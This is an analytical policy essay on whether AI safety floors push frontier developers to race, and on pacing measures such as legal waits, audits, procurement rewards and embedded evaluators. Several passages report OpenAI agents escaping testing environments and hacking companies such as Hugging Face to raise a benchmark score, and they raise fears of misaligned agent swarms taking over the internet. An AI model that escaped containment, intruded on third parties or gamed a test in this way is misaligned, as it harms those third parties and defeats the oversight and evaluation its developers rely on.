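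Two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks, and another index called MCI, don't depart from their trends as OpenAI's loss does. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested as a hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

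Part of the break could also be a measurement error. OpenAI used a small sample of text, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. He doubts that such problems explain the graph's shape, though the philosopher Toby Ord worries that they might. Data from a second developer would help, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) now includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. If the two curves turned sharply in different months, a law that began to apply to both companies on the same day would be a poor explanation.

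### AI that helps to build AI

Many people attribute the recent speed-up to AI doing more of the research. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Agents also became more successful. OpenAI's follow-up report in November estimated how often they completed a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
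|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The median researcher's daily use of AI also rose from about $600 in August to $2,400 in October, at list prices, although part of the rise may come from choosing more expensive models.

These figures explain faster progress in late 2026 better than they explain the break in February. The median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, and until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its people. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

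A better explanation for February is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining. According to gw, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. This would explain both the flat line before 2026 and the steep one afterwards. Most of that research would have taken place before either floor applied.

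Anthropic sped up at a different time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's models' scores on a version of the ECI had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

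METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. Any direct effect of a safety floor would have to fit within the remaining 20 percent, along with better training methods and other changes. However, a floor could also act through AI assistance. If losing safety as a selling point had made Anthropic want to move faster, it might have done so by giving more research to AI agents. METR's estimate doesn't rule this out, because it covers how Anthropic sped up and not why it wanted to.

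The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, which may be the same change happening later. Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration to April 2024, when the best ECI scores began to rise 90 percent faster. None of the floors applied then, so developers didn't need a floor to speed up.

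### Why the dates can't settle it

AI tools were improving anyway, so a speed-up in 2026 was likely whether or not floors intensify competition. Suppose the chance of a speed-up was 90 percent if they do and 80 percent if they don't. Observing one should then raise the estimate for the four-link argument only slightly, from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent.

Faster progress is also weak evidence of stronger rivalry. A developer that discovers a better training method will improve its models faster even if it has no competitors. Better evidence for the four-link argument would be the safest developers moving effort from safety to capability after a floor forces their rivals to improve their safety.

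### Comparisons that could work

The usual way to separate a law's effect from a general trend is to compare companies that the law covers with companies that it doesn't. Suppose covered developers shorten their release intervals from 120 days to 90, while uncovered ones go from 150 to 130. The estimated effect of the law is

(90 − 120) − (130 − 150) = −10 days

Here the law would have sped up covered developers by 10 days, and the other 20 days would be a trend that both groups shared. (Economists call this method difference-in-differences.)

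Frontier AI lacks a good uncovered group for comparison. SB 53 covers every major frontier developer, and companies below its revenue threshold have different customers and far less money. They also watch the leaders, so if a floor made the leaders go faster, smaller companies might hurry to keep up, and comparing the two groups would understate the floor's effect.

Staggered start dates worked well for studies of nursing homes because each home operates in one state, but a frontier developer releases the same model across the country. When New York's law takes effect, it will apply to companies that California already regulates, so researchers can use the later date to measure only the effect of New York's extra requirements.

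The most useful comparison would follow developers for which a floor is binding, along with the safest developer, for which it isn't. A regulator or researcher could set it up like this:

1. Before a law applies, record which duties each developer already meets.
2. Predict which developers will have to change and which one has most room to relax. Publish those predictions.
3. For several models before and after the start date, collect the dates on which training ended, safety testing began and ended, and the model went on sale.
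4. Collect each developer's computing power and staff time for safety and for capability.
5. Compare the changes, leaving out delays with another known cause, such as a government suspension.

OpenAI's reports show that a developer can measure computing power by week and research effort by area. Testing time needs a careful definition because AI can speed up tests. A developer that runs the same tests in two weeks instead of four has not become less careful, so the record should also list which tests it ran.

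Release intervals alone would be a poor measure. OpenAI's three intervals in the table have a standard deviation of about 34 days. With that much variation, a study would need roughly 180 releases before the law and 180 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-day change. Capability scores have problems too, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

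Even good data would cover only a few developers. Suppose a floor is binding for two of six developers, and those two later show the largest increases in testing time. There are 15 ways to choose two developers from six, so this would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. Internal documents and interviews could help show why a developer changed its testing.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide another comparison. The state sued in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments, and it wants a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes. If the court does so, OpenAI will have to improve its safeguards while its rivals' duties stay the same. If a rival then cut its own containment work and hired more capability researchers, that would support the four-link argument. The order would show how other developers react when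 a competitor has to become safer, though it wouldn't be a uniform floor.

### New York in 2027 and Illinois in 2028

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028. The table lists what would support each side.

| Test | Floors intensify competition | Floors calm competition |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | The safest developers cut testing after weaker rivals improve their frameworks, and move the freed staff or computing power to capability | Weaker rivals test more, and the safest developers keep their testing or add to it |
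| Illinois audits | The safest developers delete promised tests, stop running them and put the effort into capability | Developers that had neglected promised tests start running them, and their rivals feel able to take more time too |

New York's law will probably change little, because it mostly repeats California's, so if nothing happens, that will be only weak evidence against the four-link argument. The start date is still a useful check on arguments from timing. If some measure of AI progress also happens to jump in early 2027, when the law takes effect, there will be less reason to credit SB 53 with the jump in early 2026.

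The Illinois audits are a better test because they could expose a developer that hasn't kept its promises. Deleting a promise to run a safety test wouldn't be enough to support the claim that floors intensify competition, since the developer might still run the test and only want to avoid legal trouble. Moving its testers to capability work would be much stronger evidence. If the audits made weaker developers improve and the safest ones changed nothing, the claim would have failed a fair test.

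Developers have all of 2027 to rewrite their frameworks before the first audits. A regulator that wants a fair comparison should save the current versions now and ask for records of which promised tests each developer ran in 2026.

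## Choosing between higher floors, rewards for exceeding them and limits on pace

A legislator who fears that a safety floor will push developers to compete on speed can still keep the floor. They can raise it until even the safest developer has no room to relax its precautions, reward developers for exceeding it, or limit the pace of development directly.

### Raising the floor

Fear of displacement supports a high floor more strongly than a low one. In the earlier toy example, developer A has a safety score of 8 and developer B has a score of 3.

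| Floor | What B must add | What A may give up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 0, and A must add 2 |

A floor of 5 lets A shift three points' worth of effort from safety into capability. If the floor is 8, A has no effort to shift, even though the two developers may look equally safe. Displacement is therefore most likely when the floor is high enough to force careless developers to improve but still well below the level that careful developers already meet.

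A high floor is harder to write, though. The regulator has to know what an 8 consists of, and nobody seems to know that for controlling extremely capable AI, since even the two best companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have a D+. Raising the floor also costs B the most and could drive it out of the market. As in Gan's model, developers may also decide to go faster because their work has become safer.

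In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI*). Three of them would raise the floor well above today's state laws. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed companies would test the models and could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. California's law, by comparison, lets a developer use its best model for its own research without publishing a report on it.

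Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules in most areas. A federal ceiling would stop them from doing so if the federal floor turned out to be too low.

Developers would compete on whatever the tests leave out, even above a high floor. If approval depended on resisting a published list of attacks, each developer would have a reason to train its models on that list. Testers would need to keep some attacks secret and replace them often.

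### Rewarding safety above the floor

A government can reward extra safety by buying from the safest developers or by cutting their taxes. Either reward preserves safety as a way for developers to stand out, which people who fear displacement want.

The difficulty with procurement is that the reward may be small relative to a developer's safety budget. Suppose three developers have equal chances of winning a government contract that would bring $300 million in profit. If extra safety work raises one developer's chance from a third to a half, that work is worth a sixth of the profit, or $50 million. For the hypothetical developer with a $1 billion safety budget, this would justify an increase of only 5 percent. A government that wanted a larger increase would have to buy a great deal of AI, or persuade hospitals and banks to apply the same test when they buy.

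Governments can also reward weaker safeguards. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic in February 2026 for keeping its safeguards, so a developer might doubt that a model with stricter ones would win the next contract. Naming the safety test in the tender would help. An independent evaluator should run the test before the award and again after delivery, because bidders will concentrate on whatever it measures.

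A tax credit rewards spending on safety rather than results, and it could help fund the capability race. A 20 percent credit on all safety spending would give the same hypothetical developer $200 million, which it could spend on capability, even if it did no new safety work. If the credit applied only to spending above last year's level, an extra $100 million of safety work would cost the government $20 million. Tax officials would still have to decide whether training on human feedback, which can make a model both safer and more useful, counts as safety.

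Like rewards, liability can encourage developers to exceed the floor, because they must pay for harm they cause even if they met every minimum. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, prefers it to an approval process. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove carelessness (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In Choi and colleagues' model, a 10 percent rise in liability was enough to make two developers wait. But a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer is worth, leaving it unable to pay in full.

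Shareholders may reward caution too. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced that the company was postponing its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei was also asking Congress to slow down Anthropic's rivals.

Rewards have little effect on a developer that doesn't want them. xAI kept gaining business customers while it had an F for safety, and it could decline to bid for a contract that required a better grade. Rewards therefore work best in addition to a floor.

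### From the employees' letter to a legal speed limit

In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded developers "in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

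The next month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the companies' problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

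More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

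Amodei did ask, in September. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over the entire internet. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Now, he believes, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

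1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
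3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls on China.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed before the end of the month. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Legal force would make the accord a floor rather than a pacing measure, because it doesn't limit speed.

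Amodei's other two November principles would limit speed by law. One would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. The proposed wait is "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. The other would block a developer from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

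Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. The period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. Under the four-link argument, the safest developer would move in the other direction, from safety toward capabilities, but only after a floor forces its rivals to improve, which hasn't happened yet.

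On the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limit would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they name no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty.

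Perplexity would be a risky measure for a legal limit because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could stay within the limit and keep racing by putting their effort into reinforcement learning.

Limits on computing power are easier to check because they apply to physical things. A government could cap the operations in a training run or the number of chips a company owns, then inspect data centres, chip makers' sales records and electricity use. Developers would then compete to get more from each operation. If better methods made each operation three times as effective every year, a training run at the cap would after two years achieve as much as one nine times as large does today. The government would therefore need to revise the cap regularly, and race models give conflicting results on whether it would reduce the risk at all.

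A full pause would stop the training of more capable models, but Amodei considers it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Companies could also keep competing during a pause by building products from existing models, buying chips and saving up research ideas, so the race might resume at a faster pace than before.

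| Measure | What it limits | Who could verify it | Where rivalry could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing about speed | Auditors and company boards | It can continue on speed |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of its own new model in capability research | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Rivals can use the time to catch up |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The same, for every frontier developer | An agency and embedded evaluators | Bigger leaps between models |
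| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training and deployment without matching safety | Government or licensed testers | Abilities that the tests miss |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Capability relative to people | OpenAI names no one | Reinforcement learning, if perplexity is the measure |
| Cap on computing power | Operations or chips | Inspectors of data centres | More efficient methods |
| Full pause | Training of more capable models | International inspectors | Products, chips and ideas for the restart |

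### What embedded evaluators can check

Embedded evaluators matter more for a limit on pace than for most safety rules, because a developer can break a limit on pace without releasing anything. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees access like its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to bank examiners and said it couldn't veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

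The comparison with banking is only partly right. A bank examiner works for a public agency that can order the bank to change. METR's employees are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and they can only report what they find. A law like the one Amodei proposes could require every developer to admit evaluators and give an agency the power to act on their reports.

To enforce a 60-day wait, evaluators would need records of which models researchers used and for what. Such records are feasible, since OpenAI has published how much computing power its Astra-class models used each week in one type of research. Purpose is harder to judge, because a researcher who uses the new model to find flaws in a training method may be making the next model safer, more capable or both. Someone who works alongside the researchers has a better chance of judging this than an auditor who visits once a year.

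### What a 60-day wait would do to a 120-day cycle

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 120 days, or about three a year. If all capability work stopped during a 60-day wait in each cycle, the cycle would grow to 180 days and the developer would produce about two generations a year. If the developer could do equally useful work during the wait, it would still produce about three.

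Amodei's proposal falls somewhere between these cases. Researchers couldn't use the new model to improve future ones, but they could continue with the previous model. If this lets them work at a fraction *s* of their usual speed, a wait of *W* days makes the cycle

120 + *W*(1 − *s*) days

| Research speed during the wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Generations a year with a 60-day wait |
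|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days | 2.0 |
| 50% | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days | 2.4 |
| 80% | 123 days | 132 days | 138 days | 2.8 |
| 100% | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days | 3.0 |

The wait slows developers most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei wants them to slow down. If a new model is hardly better at research than the last one, the developer loses almost no time. If it doubles the speed of research, *s* is 50 percent and the developer loses 30 days.

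The current value of *s* is unknown. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took up most of the computing power that Astra stopped using. Those models may have been less useful, so this doesn't measure *s* directly, but it suggests that a developer can keep most of its computing power in use during a wait.

Häggström objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, the wait would delay that by at most 84 days. The same calculation for the legal wait gives a delay of about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But the calculation assumes that research stops during each wait. If research continued at half speed, the legal wait would add only 6 to 9 months.

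Developers could also reduce the delay by improving their models more in each generation. Two ordinary generations with full 60-day waits take 360 days. One generation with twice the improvement would take 240 days of work and a single wait, or 300 days in total. This would halve the time spent waiting, but the public would face a larger jump in capability with no intermediate model to learn from. An agency could prevent this by requiring longer waits for larger improvements. The wait would also have to apply to unfinished versions of a model, or researchers could use a nearly complete copy before training officially ends.

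The airlines' history is more relevant to limits on pace than to safety floors. Like a fixed fare, a limit on pace stops companies from competing in one way and leaves them with money to compete in others. Developers might use that money to lower prices, which would do little harm, or to buy more computing power for the next training run.

### Objections to pacing and the replies

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He suspects the leading companies want rules that suit them, and he has questioned METR's independence. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

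Whether the plan favours its author depends on which companies have to wait and after which models. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it's a poor way to raise small rivals' costs. If only models that advance the frontier had to wait, the leader would wait first and a rival 60 days behind could catch up. But if every developer had to wait after each of its own new models, all would slow down and the leader would keep its place. Secret rules carry a greater danger of capture than either version. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with a voluntary federal framework in August because the government hadn't published its rules.

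Sacks suggests that companies that want to slow down should just do so. Because these companies are the frontier, he argued, they can avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to create it. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was becoming "a panic". Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily delayed training, but each is reluctant to go much further alone, and Häggström criticises Anthropic for refusing to adopt the 60 to 90 days unless its rivals do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a common rule can secure restraint that companies wouldn't achieve by acting separately, even with good intentions.

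Sacks also opposes the antitrust waiver that would make it easier for companies to agree. He accused them of wanting the law suspended so they could "form a cartel". On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the lawsuit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, along with Amodei's earlier request for a narrow waiver to discuss safety and Altman's statement that safety work needn't wait for one.

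The cartel objection has some merit. In the contest described earlier, four developers competing for a $100 billion prize each spend $18.75 billion. If they agreed to halve their spending, each would have the same chance of winning and save about $9.4 billion. They would profit from slowing down even if they did no extra safety work, and customers would wait longer for better models. A law that imposes the same delay on every company avoids most of this problem, because the companies don't have to make an agreement and the legislature decides what they must do with the time.

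The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, including Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic's later delay and staff transfers partly answer the critics, but Amodei describes his company's new measures as experiments, so it could drop them too. If the critics are right about Anthropic, that is a reason to distrust its promises, and it strengthens the case for a legal wait with outside enforcement.

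Competition from China is the hardest objection to answer. According to Parekh, Amodei says American developers rarely lead by more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60-day wait stopped all capability work, American developers would advance at two thirds of their former speed. Chinese developers who kept their present pace would then gain about four months a year, closing a six-month gap in a year and a half and a twelve-month gap in three years. If American research continued at 80 percent speed during the wait, they would gain only about one month a year.

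Chinese developers might also slow down, because they learn from American models and need advanced chips. Amodei therefore wants tighter export controls alongside pacing. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, which makes the chips that the controls restrict, has opposed him on China throughout 2026 (Parekh). The American and Chinese governments have taken a small step towards coordination by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't verify how fast developers in either country are moving, so a cautious legislature could let the wait lapse if American developers' lead fell below a stated number of months.

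The China objection conflicts with the complaint that the wait is too short. A wait that doesn't delay American developers gives China no advantage, but it also gives safety researchers no extra time. Anyone who supports a longer wait has to either accept that American developers will lose some of their lead or find a way to slow both countries.

### Applying the checks

The table shows how the full list of checks applies to an annual audit like the one in Illinois, a government contract that favours safer models, and a 60-day wait required by law.

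| Check | Annual audit | Procurement reward | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did safety win business before? | Rarely, so there is little advantage to remove | The reward creates such business | Customers gave no sign of paying for slowness |
| What do product-quality models predict? | The laggard improves, and the leader may change a little | Developers keep a way to differ | They leave out timing |
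| What happened in other industries? | Nursing homes looked for the cheapest way to comply | None of the cases is close | Airlines found other ways to compete |
| What do race models predict? | Little change unless the auditor can delay a release | A small second prize, for safety | A slower race if research slows too |
| What does it cost a developer? | A mostly fixed sum | Nothing, unless it bids | Up to 60 days per generation |
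| What do company frameworks permit? | Developers can promise less before the audit | Nothing in them prevents a bid | Anthropic already waits 14 days |
| What have developers done since 2025? | The first audits come in 2028 | Anthropic lost a contract over its safeguards | Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training |
| Would another tool do better? | Testing the models directly | A floor, for developers that ignore rewards | A wait that grows with the size of the leap |

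The audit is the option most likely to cause the effect described in the four-link argument, though the risk is small. A clean audit might persuade buyers that all developers are equally safe, which raises the chance that the rule narrows differences between developers from 40 to perhaps 50 percent. If the other links are unchanged, the probability of the whole chain is just under 3 percent. The state could reduce it by having auditors publish detailed grades instead of a pass.

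The procurement reward widens differences in safety, so the second step in the causal chain from uniform floors to capability competition no longer holds. This depends on how the government scores the bids. If every model above a fixed mark earns the same credit, the mark becomes another floor and no bidder gains by exceeding it. A score that keeps rising with safety avoids this, but the test has to measure something that matters at the top of the scale.

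A wait doesn't make developers equally safe either, and its main dangers are bigger leaps in capability, disguised capability research and a shrinking lead over China. But it limits speed directly. AI assistance and better training methods seem to explain most of the recent acceleration, so a legislator can't expect to slow progress by weakening or removing a safety floor. The wait would also give outside testers 60 days with each new model before the developer uses it to help build the next one. If the law required its safety tests during that period, they wouldn't have to add further delay.
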